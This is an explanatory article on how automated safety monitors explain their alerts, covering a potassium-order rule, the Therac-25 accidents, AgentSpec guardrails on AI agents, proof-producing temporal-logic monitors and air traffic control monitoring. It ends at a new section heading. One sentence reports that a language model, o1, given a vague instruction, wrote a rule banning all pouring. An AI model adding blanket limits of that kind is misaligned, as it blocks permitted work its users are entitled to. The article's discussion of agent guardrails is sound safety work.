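# How automated safety systems explain what triggered an alert

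## What must a safety alert say to be explained?

An automated safety monitor is the part of a system that checks inputs or actions and determines whether to raise an alert. An alert is a signal that a situation or action may cause harm, whether or not the monitor also blocks the action or intervenes. Hospitals use monitors to check drug orders and laboratory results. Carmakers build them into braking and steering, and plant operators rely on them in control rooms. Companies that deploy AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions, such as sending a payment) put them between the model and the outside world.

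People who receive an alert tend to ask why. According to *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study about explanations in AI products, users mostly ask "why" after something surprises them, and they often mean "why this, and not what I expected?" The interviewees complained that the available tools explained only why a result occurred, not why the expected one didn't. Most alerts surprise people in this way, because they stop or warn someone who expected to go ahead.

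### One alert, taken apart

Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can kill. Doctors also prescribe potassium to patients who have too little, so an order for a patient who already has too much is an obvious target for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts or recommendations. Denver Health, an American hospital system, tried out alerts of this kind in 2002 and 2003. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* describes how Denver Health's staff adapted commercial rules to local needs. The rules were written in Arden Syntax, a language for medical rules, and covered five dangers, including drug-induced hyperkalaemia.

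The following example is invented. A hospital rule runs each time a doctor enters a new potassium order. At 06:10 the laboratory reports a patient's potassium as 5.8 mmol/L (millimoles per litre). At 14:20 a doctor orders potassium chloride for that patient, and an alert appears. The rule, written out, is:

alert at time *t* if (new potassium order at *t*) and (*t* − time of last result < 24 hours) and (last result > 5.5 mmol/L)

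The whole combination is the pattern, the facts or events that the monitor's makers built or trained it to detect. Each bracket holds a condition, a single test that was true when the alert fired, with the observed value and the limit it was compared with. The 5.5 is a threshold, the value at which the monitor starts to alert. The trigger is the event that completed the pattern, here the order at 14:20. By then the patient's potassium had been over the limit for eight hours without an alert. A message that read only "potassium 5.8" would state a true condition but not explain why the alert appeared when it did.

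The trigger is the event that arrives last and completes the rule's pattern, whatever its medical importance. *Adverse drug events with hyperkalaemia during inpatient stays* describes real rules for finding drug-related cases in hospital databases. They require a drug known to raise potassium together with diabetes, kidney failure or an age over 70, all within the five days before a potassium result above 5.3 mmol/L. In those rules the laboratory result is the trigger, and the drug is a condition that already held. In the invented rule, the drug order is the trigger and the potassium result is the existing condition. If the doctor had entered the order at 05:00 and the 5.8 had come back at 06:10, the invented rule would not have fired, because it runs only on new orders.

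Now suppose that the hospital can choose among three messages for the alert at 14:20:

- "High risk."
- "Risk score: 0.83."
- "Potassium chloride ordered 14:20. Last potassium 5.8 mmol/L, reported 06:10 today. Limit for new orders: 5.5 mmol/L, for results under 24 hours old."

"High risk" gives the doctor nothing to check. She cannot tell which risk is meant, since the patient may have an allergy and a failing kidney as well. The score looks more exact but is hardly more useful. (The rule computes no score, so this example assumes the hospital has replaced it with a learned model.) The doctor cannot tell whether the model starts to alert at 0.80 or at 0.50, whether 0.83 is a probability of harm or a position in a ranking, or which facts about the patient raised it. Printing the threshold beside the score would show by what margin the alert fired, but would give her no information about potassium.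 With the long message, she can cancel the order, notice that the result predates the patient's dialysis at noon, or realise that she has the wrong chart open. She can also spot an error in the monitor's output, which neither of the shorter messages allows.

### What an explanation can answer

The long message works because it answers, or lets the doctor work out, three things:

1. Which pattern matched? A new potassium order for a patient with a recent high result.
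2. Which observed facts made it match? The order at 14:20 and the 5.8 from 06:10, set against the limits of 24 hours and 5.5 mmol/L.
3. What would have kept the alert silent? No order, or a last result of 5.5 or less, or a last result at least 24 hours old.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists six common types of explanation, including "why" explanations for a particular output, "why-not" explanations of why the output differed from what the user expected, and "how-to" explanations, also called counterfactual explanations. Another type, "how" explanations, describes how the whole model works. These are useful to an engineer but do not explain any particular alert.

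Explaining what would have kept the alert from firing needs the most care. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) addresses this question for rule-based smart homes and offices, where a lamp may come on and puzzle the person in the room. A rule doesn't fire if at least one of its true conditions is made false. The paper's method discards changes the user can't make, such as changing the weather, and then ranks the rest. For the potassium order, this rules out "the result should have been lower", since nobody can alter a past result. The remaining options are to cancel the order or send a fresh sample. If the new result is 5.2, the same order goes through.

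Waiting would also prevent the alert. After 06:10 the next morning, the 5.8 result is too old to count, so the order goes through without an alert, even though no new test has been done and the patient is no safer. An explanation can therefore be correct about what would have prevented an alert and still be bad advice.

Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people causal and counterfactual explanations. The participants preferred plain causal ones under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. The group was small and stated preferences about household devices, so the study is at most a hint that hospital alerts should give the facts first and ways to fix the problem second.

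Two other questions sound like requests to explain the alert, but a good answer to either can leave the alert unexplained. One is why the rule exists. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?" The alert was triggered by an order and a potassium level of 5.8. The hospital has the rule to prevent deaths. A message reading "Excess potassium can be fatal" answers "what for?" but would be the same for every patient.

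Even alerts with the same purpose can use different thresholds. *Combining information from a clinical data warehouse and a pharmaceutical database* follows the French Nephrology Society in counting anything above 5.0 mmol/L as hyperkalaemia, while *A Quantitative Method for Assessment of Prescribing Patterns Using Electronic Health Records* uses 5.5. Laboratories set higher limits for telephoning a doctor. *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia* reports that guidelines in Ontario called for contact at any hour above 6.6, but only between 08:00 and 20:00 for levels from 6.2 to 6.6, whereas the laboratory service in Calgary notified clinicians at any hour above 6.2. The invented patient's level of 5.8 counts as hyperkalaemia under both definitions but would not prompt an urgent call in Ontario or Calgary. Because limits vary, stating the limit in the message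 at least lets the reader see that someone chose it.

The other question is whether the danger is real. *Frequency, Management, and Outcomes of Outpatient Hyperkalemia* followed patients whose outpatient potassium result was above 6.2 mmol/L. For about 3,300 who went to an emergency department within a day, it also included the first hospital result. The average had dropped from 6.8 to 5.3, and 38.9% of these patients were at 5.0 or below. A damaged blood sample can produce a falsely high reading, and a true level can also fall within hours. We can't tell from these figures alone how often each happened. Either way, a monitor that alerted on the outpatient result would have matched its pattern correctly, but a doctor could not have learned the patient's current potassium level from even a perfect explanation of the match.

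### Detectors, and where their explanations come from

The hospital's potassium rule is the easiest kind of monitor to explain because a person wrote down its conditions. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules that constrain AI agents. Each rule has a triggering event (the agent makes a financial transaction), conditions (the amount exceeds a limit) and an enforcement step (the user must confirm). Such a rule is a guardrail, meaning a monitor that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions against a safety policy. It has the same structure as the potassium rule, even though it guards a language model.

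Other monitors use a model that engineers have fitted to past cases. The model computes a score for each new case, and an alert fires when the score crosses a threshold. That threshold is the only condition anyone wrote down. Dozens of inputs may each have moved the score a little, but there is no list of conditions that individual inputs met.

A newer kind of monitor gives a language model a policy and an item to judge, then uses the model's verdict. The model can also produce a fluent, plausible reason, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the verdict. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the monitor to fire.

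For a written rule, software can derive the explanation from the rule and the recorded facts, if necessary as a proof tree (a step-by-step derivation). For the other two, engineers usually add an explanation afterwards, such as attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this approach for decisions with grave consequences. She criticizes fitting a second, simpler model to imitate a "black box", a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow. She argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether a particular case is among the other 10%.

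Even when an added model agrees with the original system, it may give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that this method could not show that it uses race. The same thing could happen with the potassium alert. An added model might give "patient is on the kidney ward" as the reason and be right about nearly every alert, because kidney patients often have high potassium, even if the monitor never used the patient's ward.

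Rudin proposes using models that people can read in the first place. She disputes that this reduces accuracy, and cites a three-rule model based on age and past crimes that predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. Her case is strong for data in meaningful columns, such as laboratory values. It is weaker for camera images, where she says interpretability is much harder to define, and for monitors that have to read free text, which poses a similar problem. Her argument about imitation also does not apply to every method of explaining after the fact, because an engineer who reruns the monitor with one input changed is observing the monitor itself rather than an approximation of it.

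### "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its failures from regulators' files and court depositions. On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, then went back and corrected it. She made the correction while the software was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software never registered the change. The screen showed "beam ready". When she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", the less serious of its two kinds of stop.

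A sheet on the side of the machine translated the code as "dose input 2", and the centre had no other document that explained it. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam came on again. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. The patient died five months later. Staff kept treating people with the machine for the rest of that day. Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction and got the same code, and that patient died within the month.

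The code was almost worthless as an answer to "which pattern matched?" because it covered two opposite problems, too much radiation and too little. The observed value was misleadingly low because, as Leveson and Turner explain, the intense beam had saturated the sensors that measured the dose. A fuller message in the style of the potassium alert would have printed "6 of 202 units" and pointed the operator towards an underdose. A message therefore also needs to show when a sensor has gone beyond its range. In a memorandum quoted in the sidebar *The Operator Interface*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that the software gave no such indication.

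According to the same sidebar, these messages covered up to 64 numbered malfunctions, most unrelated to patient safety. A therapist at another clinic counted around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdose accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Researchers now call this insensitivity alert fatigue.

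Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue in the accidents" and put far more weight on poor software engineering and the lack of independent hardware protection. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but there it only blew fuses. The first burst at Tyler was over before any text appeared. A clear warning might still have prevented the second press of the key, the other treatments that day and perhaps the second death.

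### Who needs the explanation

The operator at Tyler had to respond within seconds and needed to know what was wrong and what to do. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the American standard for alerts in airliner cockpits, likewise requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what action to take, if any. Alerts must also remain intelligible when several come at once.

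Designers and maintenance engineers need much more information than would fit on a cockpit display. AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day after the first accident and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked through the operator's keystrokes with her until they reproduced the fault and found that it depended on typing speed. A trace, a time-stamped record of the events and values that the monitor examined, might have shown them this directly. Leveson and Turner report that when the machine's users asked for a printed audit trail at a meeting in March 1987, AECL's representative said that memory limitations ruled it out.

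Regulators and people harmed by a system seek an explanation after the event, and they don't operate the system themselves. The second Tyler patient asked the physicist, "What happened to me, what happened to me?" He wanted an account of the event, which a list of limits and values would not have given him. The FDA wanted reasons it could check. In April 1986 AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. Leveson and Turner recount that the FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard and gave no reason for disabling the key. When AECL later proposed to keep its malfunction codes, the FDA required better warnings for operators, and by December the company's plan included meaningful error messages.

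## How can a rule-based monitor report what it matched?

When a hand-written rule fires, the monitor has already run every test in the rule, so it can explain the alert by recording those tests and the data they ran on. This record takes a line or two for a rule about a single moment. Explaining an alert from a rule about deadlines or the order of events requires a short argument, which researchers have built monitors to produce automatically.

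### Event, conditions, response

One example in *AgentSpec*, the paper on the rule language for AI agents, concerns an agent that can move its user's money. The user asks it to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, who gets money regularly. Confirming that payment each time would be a nuisance, but a new colleague may also have the name Bob. The rule for this case, with its event, condition and response in that order, is:

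```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The monitor runs the check just before any transfer. If the recipient isn't a family member, the agent pauses until the user approves or cancels the payment. A rule can also stop the agent outright, run a fixed action, or send the agent's language model the rule it broke and have it plan a different step.

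A monitor can build a log entry from the parts of an *AgentSpec* rule, although *AgentSpec* doesn't prescribe a log. An entry might read: "Rule: inspect_transfer. Event: agent about to send $100 to Bob Ellis, 10:42. Condition: recipient not a family member (true). Response: request for user's approval." The rule fires only if all its conditions are true, so nobody has to weigh one against another.

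The log can record only whether each condition was met, because a check returns just "true" or "false". One of the driving rules tests whether the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres, and the check returns "true" at both 9 metres and 2 metres. To log the observed distance beside the limit, a programmer has to make the check return the distance as well. Lists cause a similar problem. A rule for household robots stops the robot from pouring water unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If someone forgot to list the kitchen sink, the log would record that the sink can't get wet, but not that the sink was missing from the list.

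The paper tests its rules on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, it uses 25 rules and 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Summed over the categories, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules matched 333 of those programs, or 79%, although the paper claims over 90%. Most of the gap comes from two categories in which the agent wrote code without the flaw the instruction asked for, so the rules had nothing to match. Without those two categories, the share is 91%.

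The researchers then acted as the user and inspected the 333 programs that the rules had stopped. They let 58 through as harmless, including all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization" (rebuilding program objects from stored data, which can run hidden code). The log entries for those 24 would have been accurate, since each program did rebuild an object from stored data, but the data was harmless.

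The household robot carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories, down from as much as 79% for breaking and dropping things. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The vehicle obeyed the traffic law every time in eight driving scenarios. The checks took under three milliseconds on average for the code and robot agents.

In the same paper, a language model, OpenAI's o1, also wrote rules. When given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where the result would be unsafe, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring. A log of that rule would accurately record why the monitor made a bad decision, so a reader could at least see that the rule was the problem.

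Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call guardrails like these symbolic, to distinguish them from guardrails that ask a language model for a judgement. They examined the requirements in three test suites for AI agents and found that symbolic rules could enforce 74% of them, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. For example, an airline's agent must not cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Symbolic rules removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a safe alternative, which would make the agent one of the explanation's readers.

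The 74% covers only requirements that someone had already stated precisely. Of the 80 test suites that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% had no requirements precise enough to verify. Some had goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" but didn't define "unsafe".

Hong and colleagues also list *AgentSpec* among the tools that use temporal logic to constrain the order of an agent's actions, but its rules have no notation for order or time. A programmer can still write a check that searches the past hour for a forbidden sequence, because each check receives the agent's whole history. When it finds one, the check returns only "true", so the log would not show which past actions matched.

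### Rules about order and deadlines

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events, and metric temporal logic adds time limits. A monitor evaluates such a formula on a trace. Take the requirement that a pilot must repeat an instruction back within 30 seconds. In symbols it is

G (instruction → F≤30 readback)

G means "at every point in the trace", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤30 means "at some point within the next 30 seconds". Other operators refer to the past. The formula *a* S *b*, read "*a* since *b*", is true if *b* was true at some point in the past and *a* has been true at every point after that, up to now.

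Most monitors for temporal logic formulas output only "satisfied" or "violated" at each time point. "Satisfied" can mislead. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, give the rule "if raining, stop", which a robot that never stops satisfies on every dry day. They therefore label each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at each time step. On a dry day the rain rule is inactive, so a user can see that it played no part in what the robot did. The label "violated" is less informative. If the rule is "battery always above 10%" and the battery runs flat once, the rule is labelled violated at every time step, and the user has to look at the labels of its parts to find when the battery ran flat.

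### A worked proof

Explanator2, a monitor from 2023, outputs a proof tree with each verdict. Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, demonstrate it on a trace of six events and the formula

*a* S[1,2] (*b* ∧ *c*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the bracketed numbers limit how far back the monitor checks. The formula is true if *b* and *c* were both true at some point between one and two time units ago, and *a* has been true at every point since.

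The letters stand for nothing in the paper. Suppose that they describe a factory machine with a safety guard, that *a* means "guard closed", *b* "operator's key on" and *c* "supervisor's key on", and that time runs in minutes. The rule then permits the machine to start only if both keys were on together one to two minutes ago and the guard has stayed closed since. With these meanings, the paper's trace is:

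| Time-point | Minute | Guard closed (*a*) | Operator's key on (*b*) | Supervisor's key on (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 4 | yes | no | no |

A time-point is a reading's position in the trace, counted from zero. A time-stamp is the reading's minute, and several readings can share the same time-stamp.

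A conventional monitor would output "violated" at time-point 0, "satisfied" at 1 and 2, and "violated" at 3, 4 and 5. The four violations have three different causes, which this output doesn't distinguish. At time-point 0 both keys are on, but the rule requires them to have been on one to two minutes earlier, before the trace began. At 3 and 4, the keys were on recently enough, at minute 1, but the guard has opened since. At 5, minute 1 is too long ago to count, and nobody has turned both keys on again. An operator who wants to start the machine at time-point 0 need only keep the guard closed and wait, whereas waiting won't help at 5.

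Explanator2's proof for time-point 5 begins with the time window. Time-point 5 is at minute 4, so "one to two minutes ago" means minute 2 to minute 3. Time-point 0 is three minutes old and time-point 5 is happening now, so only time-points 1 to 4 fall inside the window. To prove a violation, the monitor has to show that none of those four was a moment when both keys were on and the guard stayed closed from then on.

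The guard was open at time-point 3. That rules out 1 and 2, whatever the keys were doing then, because the guard had to stay closed afterwards. Time-points 3 and 4 remain. The operator's key was off at both, so the two keys can't have been on together. In the paper's notation, where *i* ⊢⁻ *x* means "there is a proof that *x* is false at time-point *i*", the derivation is:

- 3 ⊢⁻ *a*
- 3 ⊢⁻ *b*, so 3 ⊢⁻ *b* ∧ *c*
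- 4 ⊢⁻ *b*, so 4 ⊢⁻ *b* ∧ *c*
- therefore 5 ⊢⁻ *a* S[1,2] (*b* ∧ *c*)

In a tree diagram, the conclusion is the root and the leaves are three facts that anyone can look up in the trace: the guard was open at 3, the operator's key was off at 3, and the key was off at 4.

There are other proofs of the same verdict. The supervisor's key was off at all four time-points in the window, which is enough without the guard. Lima and colleagues measure a proof by the number of rule applications in it. The proof that uses the guard has size 6, with one step for the formula as a whole, one for the guard, and two for each key reading (one to look it up and one to conclude that the keys weren't both on). The proof that uses only the supervisor's key has size 9, with one step for the formula and two for each of the four time-points. A third proof, also of size 6, uses the open guard and then the supervisor's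 key at 3 and 4 in place of the operator's.

Explanator2 always returns a proof of the smallest size, because small proofs tend to be easier to understand. That is a sensible default, but I don't think the smallest proof is the most helpful one in this example. Translated into English, the proof of size 9 is the shortest of the three: "The supervisor's key was off throughout minute 3." The proof that the tool returns could also mislead the operator into thinking that turning the operator's key would have been enough, even though the supervisor's key was off too.

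The leaves of the proof form what researchers call a sufficient set, a smallest set of facts that keeps the alert on whatever the other facts are. A counterfactual explanation identifies which readings would have had to differ for the rule to be satisfied. At time-point 5, the rule would have been satisfied only if at least two readings had been different, for example if both keys had been on at time-point 4. A monitor meant to help the operator start the machine has to compute the counterfactual explanation separately.

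### Who checks the proof?

The part of Explanator2 that searches for smallest proofs is about 4,000 lines of code. It has to keep candidate proofs in memory while the time window slides along the trace, and a programmer could easily make a mistake in it. Lima and colleagues wrote a separate checker instead of proving this code correct. The checker takes the trace, the formula and a finished proof, and confirms that each step of the proof follows the rules. They proved the checker correct with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also proved that the proof rules are sound and complete, meaning that every correct verdict has a proof and no wrong verdict does.

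A user who turns on the checker therefore doesn't have to trust the search. The checker is optional because it slows the monitor down. With the checker off, Explanator2 ran about as fast as most of the other monitors in the paper's tests on traces of 100,000 events when rules referred only to past events. It was slightly slower than those monitors when rules also referred to future events, and it used more memory in both cases.

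Proof trees avoid the problem Rudin raised about explanations added afterwards. Explanator2's verdict is whether it found a proof of satisfaction or of violation, so the proof always matches the verdict. The proof is faithful in that sense, but it may not be the only reason for the verdict, as the guard and the two keys show.

### Rules about particular people and files

Metric temporal logic treats "guard closed" as a fact with no names attached, but many safety and security rules have to connect names across events. The successor tool, WhyMon, handles such rules. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel illustrate it with a company that lets authors publish a file only if their manager approved that file within the previous seven days.

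In the example, Mallory manages Alice, and Merlin manages Bob and Charlie. Mallory approves file 152 on day 0. On day 4 Merlin approves file 163 and stops being Charlie's manager. On day 10 Bob, Alice and Charlie each publish file 163, and Charlie also publishes file 152. The rule fails on day 10, and the proof names Charlie and file 152. Within the seven-day window, the trace has events only on days 4 and 10, and nobody approved file 152 on either day.

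The proof is correct, but it covers only one of the three publications, out of four, that broke the rule. Alice published a file that only Merlin had approved, and Merlin isn't her manager. Merlin also approved Charlie's other file, but on the day Merlin stopped managing Charlie. A rule about *all* authors and files fails as soon as one pair fails, so the proof includes only one pair. Someone who dealt only with file 152 would miss the other two violations. Whoever writes the rule can avoid this by leaving the author and the file as open variables. WhyMon then explains the verdict for each combination, grouping those that share a proof to keep the output finite. For instance, all the names that appear in neither the trace nor the rule go into one group.

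In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel also tested the tool on stolen accounts, using 150 time-points from synthetic login records modelled on those of a Norwegian telecommunications company. Their rule was meant to catch a user who logs in from one country and then, within about two and a half minutes, from another. The monitor matched a known account takeover, and its explanation pointed to a login from Norway at time-point 32 and one from Romania at time-point 71, with no login by that user in between. An analyst can check those facts directly. The usual method is to compute a risk score from statistics. Lima and colleagues argue that because this method multiplies many probabilities, it is slow to establish whether a particular login was really a takeover.

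The explanations also helped the researchers find a mistake in the rule. An early draft counted a user as being in a country if all of that user's logins at the time came from there. When a user isn't logging in at all, this is true of every country. The researchers noticed the mistake because the proofs kept leading back to this case, and they rewrote that part of the rule to require that the user had not logged in. A verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" alone would have given them little help in finding it.

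### Monitoring air traffic control

The examples so far assume that someone supplies the trace. In air traffic control the events are spoken. Controllers instruct pilots by radio, and pilots must read the safety-related parts back. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, built a monitor for these conversations. Speech recognition software transcribes the radio, and a language model turns each transcript into formal facts, such as "controller instructs flight AZA545 to descend to level 120". The system merges these with the positions that aircraft broadcast and evaluates formulas on the combined trace. The formulas come from the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and follow five patterns:

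| Pattern | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded response | G(α → F≤δ β) | After an instruction to descend, the pilot reads it back within 30 seconds |
| Invariant | G(α → β) | Any aircraft on a runway has authorisation to be there |
| Precedence | ¬α W β | No landing before clearance to land |
| Pending response | G(α → ¬X¬(¬α W β)) | No second instruction of the same kind until the pilot has read back the first |
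| Bounded prohibition | G(α → ¬F≤δ β) | No descent in the seconds after an onboard order to climb |

The letters α and β stand for facts, and δ stands for a number of seconds. The sign ¬ means "not", X means "at the next time-point", and ¬α W β means that α stays false until β is true, or forever if β never becomes true.

When a rule sets a deadline, the passing of time alone can trigger an alert. Suppose a controller tells AZA545 to descend and the pilot has 30 seconds to answer. After 10 seconds of silence, the monitor raises no alert, because an answer may still come. After 30 seconds, the rule is broken, even though nothing new has happened in the cockpit or the tower. To detect a missed deadline during silence, the software adds an empty observation to the trace at the current time. A useful message would then give both the time of the instruction and the time the limit ran out.

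The monitor's report would also give the time limit, since here too somebody chose it. ICAO's rules require the readback but set no time limit for it. Luvini and colleagues chose 30 seconds and point to statistics on pilots' response times as a basis for such choices. The only deadline they took from ICAO is the five seconds pilots have to react to an order from the onboard collision-avoidance system.

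For each violation, the monitor reports the broken obligation, the position in the trace that was responsible, and the facts that held at that position. For a missing readback, that position is where the instruction was given. A proof tree would also account for each later time-point at which no readback came. A controller with a dozen aircraft on the radio probably prefers the shorter report, but an investigator who wants to check the verdict also needs the trace.

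Luvini and colleagues tested the logic and the whole system separately. To test the logic, they took 255 real events and altered what followed, for instance by deleting a readback or delaying it until half a second past the deadline. This gave 1,495 synthetic situations, 831 of them violations, and the monitor returned the expected verdict in every one. The situations covered five of the eight groups of rules. The results show that the program evaluates formulas correctly when the facts it receives are right.

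To test the whole system, annotators marked every violation in three busy hours of traffic recorded in 2022 at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania, without seeing the monitor's output. They found 12, mostly involving readbacks. With the best language model for reading transcripts, the monitor had a precision of 0.79 (the share of its alerts that were right), a recall of 0.92 (the share of real violations that it found), and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.85. These figures are consistent with 14 alerts, 11 of them right. With so few violations, finding one more or one fewer would change the recall by about eight percentage points.

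That model took about 1.6 seconds per radio message, and the paper reserves it for reviewing recordings. The paper proposes a smaller, faster model for live use, which scored an F1 of 0.62, equivalent to 8 correct alerts out of 14. Both tests used the same formulas and recordings, so the extra errors came from misrecognized speech. Every alert includes its evidence, even when the alert is wrong, so a controller using the faster model would see a precise, well-formed reason for each alert, although nearly half the alerts would be false.

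### Two accidents replayed

Luvini and colleagues also ran the monitor on traces of two accidents, which they reconstructed from the official investigation reports. In one of them, a Tupolev airliner collided with another aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on the two planes. At 21:34:56, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system ordered a climb while the aircraft was descending on the controller's instruction. Under ICAO's procedures, the onboard order takes precedence.

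The monitor raised its alert at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision, when the five seconds allowed for reacting had run out. In the style of the potassium alert, the message might be: "Onboard order to climb 21:34:56. Aircraft still descending 21:35:01. Limit: 5 seconds." Two seconds later, the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which triggered a second rule that prohibits such instructions while an onboard order is active.

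The match identifies a broken obligation but does not establish fault. The monitor also flagged that the crew never reported the onboard order to the controller, so the controller had not heard about it on the radio when giving the second instruction. The replay could use the order because investigators recovered it afterwards. A live monitor on the ground would have to receive it from the aircraft or infer it from the aircraft's movements.

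The other accident happened at Lexington, Kentucky, on 27 August 2006. The crew of Comair flight 5191 had clearance to taxi to runway 22, but took off from runway 26, which was shorter and unlit. The aircraft overran the runway, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. In the replay, the monitor first fired at 06:05:15, when the first officer used the wrong call sign. It fired again three seconds later, because the take-off clearance didn't specify a runway. At 06:06:16, 19 seconds before the impact, it matched a take-off from the wrong runway. The aircraft was already accelerating by then, and Luvini and colleagues don't claim that the crew could have stopped in time.

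Two details limit what we can conclude from this timeline. The requirement to name the runway in a take-off clearance was not in force in 2006, so the alert at 06:05:18 applies a later rule to the flight. At 06:05:24 the aircraft crossed the line where it should have waited for permission, but the reconstructed position data didn't show it on the runway until 06:06:00. The alert for entering a runway without authorisation therefore came 36 seconds late and carried the wrong time.

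### What a correct derivation depends on

Someone has to write the rule first, and if a danger breaks no written rule, the monitor raises no alert to explain. The two accidents suit the monitor because Luvini and colleagues chose cases that stemmed from breaches of written procedure. According to Hong and colleagues, about a quarter of the requirements they analysed can't be written in this form, even though people had already stated them precisely. A precise rule can also differ from what its author meant, as the early draft of the login rule did.

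Proofs can also get long, because showing that something did not happen takes a fact for every time-point in the window, while showing that it did happen takes only one. Lima and colleagues describe a signal that must recur every three time units. The proof that it failed to recur must show, for each of the four time-points from 58 to 61, that neither the signal nor a fresh start of the sequence occurred. A rule with a one-week window, on a system that records an event every second, would need hundreds of thousands of such facts. Lima and colleagues concede that proofs "can be huge" and may contain the entire trace.

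Lima and colleagues use an interactive table in which the user clicks a verdict to see the facts directly behind it, then clicks one of those facts to go a level deeper. They measured the tool's speed and memory use but did not test whether users understood the explanations better. The WhyMon version of the table struggles with complicated rules on traces of more than 500 time-points. The command-line version took 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of logins, which barely keeps up with real time. They propose that a fast monitor without explanations search the full trace and pass a short stretch around each violation to WhyMon. That seems workable if the stretch reaches back far enough to include everything the rule refers to.

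The trace is the hardest part to check. Explanator2's checker confirms that a proof follows from the recorded facts, but it cannot confirm that those facts are true. A monitor with a flawless proof system would have derived an underdose from the reading of the Therac-25's saturated sensors, and a verified checker would have approved the derivation. Misheard radio messages and errors by a vehicle's cameras have the same effect. Gaps in the record can also mislead. If a controller authorised a runway entry before the recording began, the monitor will report that the authorisation is missing, and Luvini and colleagues warn that only evidence from outside the trace can settle such a case.

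A designer can make these errors easier to catch by showing the source next to the derived fact, so that users can compare them. If an air traffic system concludes that a pilot read back the wrong level, its alert could include the transcript it relied on and a button to replay the two seconds of audio. The controller, who heard the original, would often recognise a mistake by the system at once.

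## Which inputs pushed a model's score over the limit?

A learned model's only explicit rule is its threshold, so an engineer who wants to explain an alert beyond "score 0.83, limit 0.80" has to work back from the score to the inputs. There are several ways to do this, and they can attribute the same alert to different inputs.

### From score to alert

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will get worse within 24 hours. Given one patient who will deteriorate and one who won't, the model scores the first higher about 79% of the time (a measure called the AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold of 0.47, it alerts on 26.6% of deteriorations, and about three in four of its alerts are false. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorations but cause more false alerts.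 Two hospitals using different thresholds could therefore run the same model on the same patient and get an alert in only one.

A system may apply a further rule to the score before it raises an alert. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a hospital network where doctors get a red alert if a patient's predicted risk of death reaches one threshold, or if its rise since the previous day reaches another. They also get a daily chart of how much each input contributed to that day's risk. When the rise triggers the alert, the chart doesn't quite explain it, because it breaks down that day's risk and not the change since the previous day.

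*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that explaining a model's score is a different task from explaining the decision made with it, and that the most popular methods were designed only to explain scores.

### Dividing up the score

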